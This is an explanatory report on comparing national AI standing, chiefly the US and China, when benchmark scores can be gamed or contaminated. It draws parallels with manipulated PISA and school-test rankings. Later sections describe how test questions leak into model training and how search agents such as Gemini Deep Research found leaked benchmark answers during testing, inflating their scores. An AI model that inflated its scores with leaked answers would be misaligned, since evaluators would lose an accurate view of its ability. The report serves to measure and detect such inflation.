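# Measuring national standing in AI when benchmarks can be gamed and contaminated

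## What is being compared, and what makes an indicator reliable

National standing in artificial intelligence (AI) means how well a country is doing in the field compared with other countries. It has no agreed unit of measurement, so governments, investors and journalists use substitutes such as the test scores of a country's AI models, the chips in its data centers, its research papers and patents, and the share of its people who use AI. Most of these comparisons are between the United States and China.

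The substitutes give different answers even to the narrow question of whose models are better. In spring 2026, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), put the American lead at 2.7 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put it at an average of seven months since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the standards agency NIST, put it at eight months. By CAISI's reading, the results that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its new model, V4, implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

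The figures in months all rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The 2.7 percent figure rests on a looser measure, the votes of people who compare models' answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

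The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States. Readers often confuse the two because most Chinese labs publish their weights and the leading American labs do not, as Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional advisory commission. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In Stanford HAI's data for March 2026, the best Chinese model had 1,464 points and the best open-weight model had 1,454, so the best Chinese model was not open-weight.

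### Four meanings of national standing

"Standing" can mean at least four different things, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

| What "standing" can mean | Usual indicators | What the indicators miss |
|---|---|---|
| The best models a country's developers can make | Benchmark scores, expert or public ratings | Whether the country could do it again |
| The means to make more: chips, power, people | Computing capacity, spending, electricity supply, headcounts | How well anyone uses them |
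| The research base | Papers, citations, patents, researchers | Work that companies keep secret |
| How widely people and firms use AI | Surveys, user accounts, downloads | Whose models they use, and whether the use does any good |

A test score describes one model on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether the developer can still buy the chips it used to train that model, so anyone who wants to know about the next model has to count chips. Chip counts measure what a country could do, but two labs with equal hardware can produce very different models. Papers are an awkward measure of national standing because a published method is available to readers in every country. A country with no frontier developer may still have a population that works every day with AI models built elsewhere.

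Evaluators of public programs sort indicators into inputs, outputs and outcomes, and the same sorting helps here. Inputs are what goes into the work, such as money, chips and researchers. Outputs are what the work directly produces, such as a model or a paper. Outcomes are the changes people wanted from the work, such as higher productivity, better medicine or a stronger army. The labels depend on whose work is being measured, since a model is an output for the lab that trains it and an input for the factory that runs it.

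The answer depends heavily on the kind of indicator chosen. On inputs, Luong cites estimates of at least $350 billion in AI capital spending by four American companies in 2025, against less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers. The largest American training run in the same paper, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. On output, Stanford HAI found near parity. China leads on one measure of uptake. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. That count excludes nearly all of the leading American labs' models, because those labs rarely release the weights that outsiders would need to modify and repost them.

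Outcome indicators are the scarcest. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found an overwhelming American advantage in capital, but no economy-wide sign yet of the productivity gains that would justify the investment. It concluded that no single metric is enough. In its reading, Washington is counting on having the most capable models and Beijing on adoption at scale. If that reading is right, the choice of indicator nearly decides which country ranks first, because ranking by model scores judges China by the American strategy, and ranking by adoption judges the United States by the Chinese one.

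### Which country a model or a machine belongs to

Every national figure also needs a rule for assigning what it counts to a country. The rule could be based on where the firm has its headquarters, where the machines are, who owns them, or who uses them. In AI these criteria often point to different countries, though for a carmaker with one factory they usually point to the same one.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 is a small example. CAISI ran the Chinese developer's model in the cloud on H200 and B200 chips, which the American company Nvidia designs. That work counts as Chinese AI in a tally by developer headquarters and as American AI in a tally by user. In a tally by site or owner, the result depends on the cloud provider.

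Epoch AI assigns each model to the country of the organization that made it, but that country is ambiguous for Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists DeepMind's older models Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022) as British only, although Google had owned the company since 2014, and lists the newer Gemini models as both British and American. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in that table, so a British minister could claim a share of the frontier, even though Epoch AI's summary of the same data attributes every frontier model since 2023 to the United States.

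Each of the four rules suits a different question. Headquarters is a fair guide to who knows how to build a model. The site matters most for judging which government could inspect the machines or cut their power. Owners decide who may rent the capacity, and users, who may live far from the machines, get the benefit. A ranking goes wrong when it applies one rule to models and another to chips and then adds the results.

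### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

So far the difficulties would exist even if nobody cared about the results. People do care, and that changes the numbers.

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, presented his work at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank later identified one of his papers there as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The reprinted version of *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) explains that his subject was Britain's unhappy experience with a new system of monetary control.

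Goodhart's original observation was more specific than the slogan. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his encyclopedia entry, he recalled that central banks in the early 1970s had each looked for the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relationship to national income, and had then made that measure their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property crash could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

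Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programs, arrived at a similar rule in 1976. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Unlike Goodhart, he added that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

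One of Campbell's cases closely resembles the problem with AI benchmarks. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued that they had fulfilled the contract, because it defined success as a higher score on that test. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the vote totals despite elaborate safeguards, yet believed the census, which had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for much.

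Goodhart called his law a throwaway line based on limited observation, and Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, so their laws give the direction of the effect but not its size. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) provides a simple model for calculating the size. Suppose a public formula multiplies some indicator by a weight β. A person scored by the formula can inflate the indicator by an amount *a*, at a cost of (*c*/2)*a*², so the cost rises faster than the inflation. That person gains β*a* from the inflation and does best by choosing *a* = β/*c*, which raises the final score by β²/*c*. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the distortion in the score, while halving the cost of faking the indicator doubles it.

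In this version of the model, inflating a score is equally hard for everyone, so everyone inflates by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. An analyst who knows how hard it is can subtract the inflation. Everyone still inflates, because the analyst would mark down anyone who stopped along with the rest, so the effort is wasted. Countries and companies are unlikely to be so evenly matched. If one can inflate its score more easily than a rival, or has fewer scruples about doing so, the ranking can change too, and subtracting the same amount from every score won't restore it.

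### Four ways a number can mislead

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a mathematics benchmark when its real ability would earn it 70. The ten-point gap could have several different causes.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in what a model learned from or can look up. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate. Gaming means raising an indicator without raising the ability behind it, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. The two overlap when a developer trains on the test on purpose. Stanford HAI notes that Meta faced accusations in 2025 that it had specially tuned variants of Llama 4 for a leaderboard and had trained the model on test data, and that the company disputed both.

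Selective reporting gives a false picture of a model even if every published score is accurate. A developer runs many tests, or one test in many settings, and publishes only the results that make the model look good.

Honest measurement error can also push a score either way. Some benchmark questions are faulty. Evaluators also give models different instructions and allow them different amounts of thinking, and CAISI acknowledges that such differences tend to make its scores on one widely used programming test lower than other evaluators'. Reports about errors can also be wrong. Stanford HAI puts the share of invalid questions in popular benchmarks at anywhere from 2 percent to 42 percent, but the axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share that proved invalid among the fifty questions a screening method found most suspicious. If that is what the chart plots,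 the share of invalid questions in the whole test could be far lower.

These causes need different remedies. Fresh questions deal with contamination but do little about selective reporting. To prevent that, the evaluator has to fix the list of tests in advance. More questions and repeated runs reduce random error but not deliberate bias. It is hard for outsiders to tell which cause is present. The difference between DeepSeek's implied two months and CAISI's eight could come from leaked questions, a flattering choice of tests, or V4 being better at the things DeepSeek chose to test.

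### Five questions to put to any indicator

1. Is it valid? Validity is how far an indicator measures what people say it measures. The count of modified Qwen models is a decent measure of what developers do with open-weight models. As a measure of how much the world uses Chinese AI it is much weaker, since one modified version may have a million users and another none.

2. Can anyone manipulate it? Here the model of Hennessy and Goodhart suggests what to look for: how much weight the number carries, and how cheaply someone could move it. A number on which nothing depends, like Campbell's census, may be trustworthy with hardly any safeguards, though it can lose that quality as soon as a government adopts it as a goal.

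3. Can outsiders check it? Anyone with enough hardware can rerun a test on an open-weight model. Training compute is another matter. Epoch AI's table gives figures for both Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max and labels both "Speculative", and for Gemini 3 Pro it has no figure at all. This question also pulls against the previous one. A test that everybody can inspect is a test that developers can train on, while an evaluator who keeps the questions secret is asking the public for trust.

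4. How much does it cover? Public rankings include only the models that evaluators can get at, so whatever a lab has built and not released is missing. Spending figures depend on whose spending counts. Beside the estimate of under $40 billion for China's large cloud providers, Luong mentions another, from Bank of America, that put Chinese capital spending on AI for the same year at $98 billion.

5. How fast does it date? Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, which means that the top models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. The comparisons built on those tests age just as quickly. CAISI published its eight-month figure on May 1, 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, and within a day of testing, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese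 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recounted, the argument about the size of the gap had started again.

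## How school-test rankings have been gamed, and how that was found out

Schools have been ranked by test scores for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have had time to check which gains were real.

The best-known international ranking comes from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, the OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), compared the method to an opinion poll, with those students representing about 33 million. As with a poll, the results are skewed when the students who take the test differ from those who don't.

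### How PISA draws its sample

Under the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025), an international contractor normally draws the sample of schools, at least 150 in most countries. A country taking the standard computer-based test must test at least 6,300 students. Each school lists all its 15-year-old students, and the country's own PISA office samples from the list using software that the contractor has set up. A government therefore has little influence over which students are selected, but more over which of them drop out of the sample afterwards.

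Schools may excuse students with certain disabilities and recent arrivals who have had less than a year of teaching in the test language. Excused students and students in excluded schools may together make up no more than 5 percent of the students the country is supposed to cover. At least 85 percent of the chosen schools must take part, and at least 80 percent of the chosen students in them. Each chosen school has a backup, and OECD rules have let a country use backups to make up a shortfall if at least 65 percent of the original schools agreed to take part.

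These allowances multiply. A country that only just met all three limits would test 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.65 of its students, so it could miss about a third of them and still be within the rules. Statisticians give extra weight to the students who most resemble the missing ones, which helps only to the extent that the two groups are alike. The calculation leaves out teenagers who have left school.

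If schools exclude a share *e* of their students, and those students would have scored *d* points lower on average than the rest, the published average is too high by *e* × *d*. If the excluded students would have scored 100 points lower, which is about one standard deviation on PISA's scale, exclusions at the 5 percent limit add 5 points to the average. That would have been enough to lift France past Norway and the United States in the science table of the OECD's *PISA 2015 Results in Focus* (2018).

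### Who gets tested

In 2025 the Spanish region of Catalonia far exceeded the limit on excluding students. Its schools excluded 591 of the 2,545 students sampled, according to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026). Six were excluded for a physical disability and 92 for knowing too little of the language. The other 493 were excluded for "cognitive, behavioral, or emotional disability", the category that leaves schools the most room for judgment. The exclusion rate was 23.2 percent, up from 5.6 percent in 2022, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026).

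Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reports that Catalonia's scores rose from 477 to 502 in science, from 462 to 473 in reading and from 469 to 474 in mathematics, in a round when Spain as a whole fell in reading and mathematics. Nobody knows how the excluded students would have done. If they had scored 100 points lower, their absence would have added about 6 points in 2022 and 23 in 2025. That difference of nearly 18 points would be more than the gain in reading or mathematics, and most of the gain in science. The OECD judged that the exclusions had most likely pushed the scores up. It kept Spain's national result but did not report Catalonia's separately.

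According to the official account, the cause was carelessness. Schools decided for themselves which students to exclude, and nobody checked those decisions in advance. Catalonia's president, Salvador Illa, told parliament that the briefing for schools had left out the 5 percent limit on exclusions. *PISA errors were 'serious and unacceptable', Catalan president says* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that Spain's national evaluation institute warned the Catalan assessment council a week before testing ended. Investigators could not establish that the warning reached any school, and the council never told the education minister. One opposition party accused the government of concealing the problem. Whatever the motive, the scores alone would have looked like a success. The inflation was discovered because PISA requires a count of the students left out of the test.

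Smaller breaches are common. In the 2022 round, sixteen countries exceeded the exclusion limit, according to Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026). Apart from Ukraine, which was at war, Denmark had the highest exclusion rate, at 11 percent. More Danish students had been diagnosed with dyslexia, and the test did not work with their electronic reading aids. Sweden excluded 7.4 percent, and nobody could determine why. The OECD published these results with warnings. Six countries, including Canada and the United States, carry a similar warning for 2025, according to the OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025*.

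*Is Canada Really an Education Superpower?*, a 2021 paper by the education researcher John Jerrim of University College London, Jake Anders and colleagues, calculated that Canada's 2015 sample covered only about half of its 15-year-olds, against more than 90 percent in Finland, Estonia, Japan and South Korea. Exclusions for special needs, schools that declined to take part and absent students all contributed. In a separate paper on the 2018 round, Jerrim put total non-participation in the United Kingdom at around 40 percent and found clear evidence of bias in the samples for some parts of the country. Canada's true rank depends on how the missing half would have scored, which can't be determined from the results of the students who took the test.

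Malaysia's PISA 2015 result led to accusations of rigging. Only 51 percent of the schools first chosen took part, and backup schools raised the figure to 98 percent, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Did the Education Ministry influence PISA 2015 results?* The Democratic Action Party pointed out in *Did the Ministry of Education try to rig the PISA 2015 sample* that participation had been 99 percent or more in the two previous rounds, and asked whether the ministry had wanted to keep weaker schools out. The party had grounds for suspicion but no proof. The OECD printed Malaysia's 2015 results only in tables, and in *Malaysia* (2019) it ruled out comparing them with other years.

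### Which population counts as the country

Even a well-drawn sample can mislead if it comes from the wrong population. Shanghai came first in all three PISA subjects in 2009 and 2012, but Tom Loveless, an American education researcher, argued in Brookings' *Lessons from the PISA-Shanghai Controversy* (2014) that its results had this problem. Under China's household registration system, *hukou*, the children of rural migrants inherit a rural registration even if they are born in the city. They could attend Shanghai's primary and middle schools, but its academic high schools took very few of them, and they had to sit the university entrance exam in their home province. Many families sent their children away as they approached high-school age, when PISA tests students.

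Loveless's main evidence was a count of 15-year-olds. Across all participants, they made up an average of 1.29 percent of the population. At that rate, a city of 23 million would have about 300,000, but PISA reported 108,056.

Andreas Schleicher, the head of PISA, rejected the charge. He wrote in *Are the Chinese cheating in PISA or are we cheating ourselves?* that resident migrants were included in Shanghai's sample, as they were elsewhere. He acknowledged that the sample covered only 79 percent of the city's 15-year-olds, but the United States had covered less than 90 percent of its own. He and Shanghai's PISA coordinator, Zhang Minxuan, also blamed the one-child policy for the shortage of teenagers. Loveless replied that children under 15 were a larger share of the population in China than in Germany or Japan.

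Schleicher and Loveless were largely arguing about different things. Schleicher was defending how students were sampled from those living in Shanghai, while Loveless (2014) had said outright that "this is not a sampling issue." Shanghai's coverage rate doesn't include children who had already left for a village in another province. Loveless's estimate is rough, though, because a city that attracts working-age adults will have a low share of teenagers even if it turns no child away. The gap of about 190,000 is therefore a reason to suspect exclusion, but it isn't a count of excluded children. The OECD's own economists supported his account of how children were excluded, writing in 2013 that migrant children in Shanghai could attend only vocational high schools.

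In 2015 Shanghai entered PISA together with Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong. Sixth Tone (2016) reported that China no longer led the world in educational achievement. For 2018 Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and China ranked first again. *Students in B-S-J-Z (China) rank first in PISA 2018 survey* (China college) lists the scores.

| Subject | 2015, with Guangdong | 2018, with Zhejiang | Change in points |
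|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 518 (10th) | 590 (1st) | +72 |
| Reading | 494 (27th) | 555 (1st) | +61 |
| Mathematics | 531 (6th) | 591 (1st) | +60 |

In the OECD's 2015 table, no whole country had improved by an average of more than 26 points per three-year round. *The Children PISA Ignores in China* (Loveless, 2019) reports that Chinese education experts attributed the jump to the change of province, because Guangdong has many migrant workers and its north resembles the Chinese interior. Student coverage also rose, from 63.9 percent in 2015 (Save Our Schools, an Australian campaign group, *PISA Rankings Are Misleading Because of Differences in Student Coverage*) to 81 percent in 2018 (OECD, *B-S-J-Z (China)*, 2019). Wider coverage usually brings in weaker students, so it is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

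Chinese authorities approve the provinces that take part in PISA. The four in the 2018 round had 13 percent of China's population, and only 4.9 percent of the students tested there lived in rural areas or small villages. The same four had the highest scores in science and mathematics in 2025, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

Argentina's line in the 2015 table has a similar problem. La Nación's *Pruebas PISA* reported that the national sample was too small to compare with 2012. The OECD therefore showed the city of Buenos Aires instead, which had the fastest improvement in the table in all three subjects. A reader who took the city's results for Argentina's would have thought the whole country's schools had improved that fast.

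### How hard the students try

Spain's 2018 PISA data met every technical standard, but the OECD still withheld the reading results. Many students had answered one section, a quick check of reading fluency, in a way that OECD analysts called "obviously not representative" of their real ability. *What happened with PISA 2018 in Spain?* recounts that the OECD announced the decision in November 2019 and published the scores the following July. A study released with the scores cited the timing of the test, among other factors. In some regions, students took PISA, which has no consequences for them, close to exams that counted toward their grades.

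In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Uri Gneezy and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They gave high-school students in the United States and Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 questions from past PISA mathematics tests. Just before the test, they gave some of the American students 25 one-dollar bills and told them they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. Some of the Shanghai students got a comparable offer in yuan. The other students took the test without payment. Since no student knew about the money in advance, it couldn't have changed what they had studied.

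The paid Americans attempted more questions and got more of them right. The money made no significant difference in Shanghai, as one would expect if the students there were already trying hard. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort across the United States would raise its PISA mathematics score by 22 to 24 points, which would have moved the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 ranking.

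The change of rank is the weaker part of the finding, because it extends results from a handful of schools to a whole country and assumes that students everywhere else would try exactly as hard as before. The evidence that some of the gap between American and Shanghai scores came from effort on the day is much stronger, because the students who got paid were chosen at random.

### Teaching to the test, and cheating

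PISA gives teachers little reason to drill their classes for it. Most schools are never selected to take it, students get no grade, and the OECD keeps the questions secret so that it can reuse them in later rounds. The best evidence on inflated scores comes from American tests that whole school systems took every year and that had consequences for the schools.

In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large urban school district that had replaced one standardized test with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to the old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, and these students scored about half a school year below those who had taken it when it was the district's official test. Scores on the new test had risen with no sign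 that students knew more mathematics.

The old test served here as an audit test, a second test of the same ability with no consequences attached to its results. Researchers use audit tests to check whether gains on the official test are real. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on the official test but only 0.1 on the audit test, the remaining 0.4 is suspect.

Texas had reported large gains on the state test it used to rate schools. In 2000, Stephen Klein and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared those gains with Texan results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and gives no scores to individual schools. The gains on the state test were generally several times larger. The state test also showed the gap between white students and students of color shrinking fast, while NAEP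 showed it growing slightly. Some of the progress was real, since Texan fourth-graders had gained more in mathematics on NAEP than the country as a whole.

A difference between results on two tests doesn't prove inflation, because the tests may cover different material. A school that teaches the state's curriculum should gain more on the state's test, which could explain part of the Texas result. This explanation is weaker for Koretz's district, which had recently used the audit test to judge its own schools.

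In *Rotten Apples*, from 2003, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched years of Chicago answer sheets for signs of cheating by school staff. They suspected a class if its scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and its answers also showed strange patterns, such as the same string of answers from many students, or students who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary-school classrooms each year.

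Chicago's school system then let them check the method. In 2002 it retested about 120 classrooms under close supervision. The classes they suspected lost more than a full grade's worth of progress on average. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept most of those gains, so the retest also cleared their teachers.

### Where AI models differ from students

Teaching to the test is the form of gaming most similar to what happens with AI benchmarks. A model trained on the test questions is much like a student drilled on them, and an audit test works the same way for both. Researchers have already tried this with AI by writing new versions of existing benchmarks.

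Inflating a score takes less work in AI than in schools, because a developer has to train a model only once, while a school system has to drill every new class of students. By Hennessy and Goodhart's reasoning, the easier inflation is, the more of it there will be. Checking a score can also be easier in AI, at least for open-weight models, because a rerun tests the same model, whereas a student retested in the autumn has had months to learn or forget.

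Effort has a rough counterpart in the amount of thinking an evaluator allows, though a model doesn't lose interest because exams are coming.

School tests and AI benchmarks differ in who gets tested. PISA is supposed to describe all of a country's 15-year-old students, so leaving out the weak ones is a fault. In AI, a country in effect enters only its best model. That is a fair way to measure what its best developers can make, but it provides little information about its other developers, and one new model can change a country's rank as abruptly as the switch from Guangdong to Zhejiang did. It also means that AI rankings have no equivalent of the exclusion rate that revealed the problem in Catalonia. Developers don't have to report how many versions of a model they tried or how many tests they left out.

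Audit tests also stay useful for longer in schools than in AI. NAEP remained a useful check on Texas because the state rated its schools by a different test. In AI, once a test becomes trusted, developers want to quote it in their announcements, and when they do, another test is needed to audit it.

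## How test questions leak into models and inflate scores

Test questions can get into any stage of a language model's training. Developers start with pretraining on trillions of words, mostly from the web, then train the model on smaller sets of worked examples. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. A model with a search engine can also find test questions during the test.

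### Five routes from the test to the model

Test questions leak most simply when a model's training data includes a copy of them. Many benchmarks are built from material that was already on the web. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming until 2026, uses 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The bug reports and the programmers' own fixes are public on GitHub, a code-sharing site where AI developers also collect training data.

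Copies of test questions can also enter the later, more carefully chosen training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of the model Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, publishes its training data, so outsiders could find the mistake, which the Olmo team has since fixed.

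A model can learn the answer to a test question from a paraphrase or translation that shares almost no words with it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data for text that poses the same problem as a test question or reveals its solution. They found at least one such near-duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the questions in a test drawn from the programming-contest site CodeForces. MBPP includes tasks like flattening a nested list, for which thousands of programmers have independently written code. Many of the near-duplicates therefore probably aren't copies of the test, but training on them still prepares a model well for it.

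Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. If one of those models memorized test questions, or someone gave it test questions and asked for similar ones, its text passes them on to the new model. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after developers delete every exact copy: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, outputs of stronger models and synthetic exercises.

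Repeated tuning against a public test inflates the score even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, runs each on the same benchmark and keeps the one that scores highest. Part of its lead over the others is luck with those particular questions. This is gaming rather than contamination, but an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which one inflated it.

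Finally, an agent with web access can look up the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on six medical benchmarks and recorded three kinds of leak: search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

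While searching, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in another exam benchmark, MedMCQA. It got about 97 percent of those questions right, compared with 84 percent of those for which it found only a pointer to the benchmark. That 13-point gap, on a quarter of the questions, would inflate the overall score by roughly 3 points. Wang and colleagues put the largest effect, on a set of hard biology and chemistry questions, at 4 percent. These estimates are rough because they compare different questions. For example, Tongyi got 90 percent right even where it found no copy of the benchmark, probably because easy questions take less searching.

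### What each detection method misses

Developers usually look for leaks by searching for shared wording. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues ran these and other published filters on the near-duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent, and all the filters together removed 11 percent for CodeForces and less than 1 percent for MBPP. Searching for shared wording also requires the training data, which the leading developers keep private.

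Outsiders can look for leaked test questions by prompting the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether they would write out the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems exactly, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completed 3.8 percent. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly after seeing only the first part. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model, Qwen completed none and answered 2 percent correctly.

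The finding explained why other researchers had seen Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when training rewarded random answers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. On MATH-500, the random rewards had apparently just made it easier for the models to produce answers they had already memorized.

The truncation test needs a baseline because some endings are easy to guess. Wu and colleagues also ran it on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest held after both models came out. Given the first 80 percent of each problem, Llama completed the text of 3 of the 30 exactly, and Qwen completed 5. The test can also miss a model that learned from a paraphrase and cannot recite the original. Even a clear positive result doesn't show how many points the memorized questions added to a model's score.

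Benchmark makers can mark their files with a canary, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then remove any document containing the code from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on the file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends password protection and strict filtering for such markers. But filtering misses a question that someone pastes into a forum without the marker, and nobody had a reason to put markers on the GitHub pages from which SWE-bench took its tasks.

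Another method compares questions from before and after a model's training. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics contests within days of each contest. Because difficulty can vary between years, it compares models with human contestants, and a model should land at about the same human percentile in both years. By this measure, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on the 2024 AIME, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points too high. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that training sets are less likely to include.

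Using recent contests does not guarantee that models haven't seen the questions. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME had already been online in similar form, though these were mostly the easier ones. A contest is also new only to models that existed before it was held. GPT-5 and Grok 4 average above 90 percent on the 2025 contests in MathArena's table, but both came out months after those contests.

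### Measuring inflation with a fresh test

The most direct check is to write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible, and then subtract:

inflation = public score − score on a matched fresh test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school word problems, with their scores on a new parallel test, GSM1k. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write the new test without any help from AI. Its 1,205 problems match the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In a 15-minute trial, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the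 old. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both tests.

These are some of the results, in percent. The last column divides the inflation by the share of fresh questions the model got wrong.

| Model (developer, country) | GSM8k | GSM1k | Inflation | Inflation ÷ fresh errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI, China) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 12 |
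| Yi-34B-Chat (01.AI, China) | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta, US) | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta, US) | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (Mistral, France) | 42.8 | 41.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral, France) | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, US) | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 3 |

Take the smaller Yi model. Its inflation is 43.7 − 35.7 = 8.0 points, and with this number of questions the margin of error is about 4 points either way. Mistral 7B's inflation is 42.8 − 41.9 = 0.9. On the public test the Chinese model leads the French one by 0.9 points, and on the fresh test it trails by 6.2. Its position changed by 7.1 points, which is exactly the difference between the two inflations. The same is true of any two models A and B:

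public lead of A over B = fresh lead of A over B + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

If both models' scores are inflated equally, the last term is zero, so public scores give the right order and the right gap. A fresh test that is slightly too easy or too hard also leaves the comparison accurate, as long as it shifts both models' scores equally.

Contamination and inflated scores can each occur without the other. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8k, as a sign of whether it had been trained on the test. The rank correlation between this measure and score inflation was only 0.36. One family of models had been trained on a few of the problems but showed hardly any inflation. Another model's score was inflated by 7.2 points, though there was little sign that it had been trained on the text. They suspected that its training on synthetic solutions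 had passed on the reasoning without the questions.

A matched fresh test can also miss contamination, as the work on near-duplicates shows. Spiesberger and colleagues took MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and wrote near-duplicates of half its questions. They mixed these into a training set, where they made up 500 of 10,000 examples. On the other half of the questions, which had no duplicates in the training set, models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. That half is as good a matched fresh test as anyone could write, yet the formula above would have counted the whole gain as real ability.

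To find out whether such a gain is narrow, researchers need an audit test in a different format, like the ones that exposed inflated scores in schools. Spiesberger and colleagues used a set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 did not improve on them, but it was already close to guessing, so the result means little. The 10 points may also be too high an estimate for most benchmarks, because the researchers estimated the duplication rate from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates.

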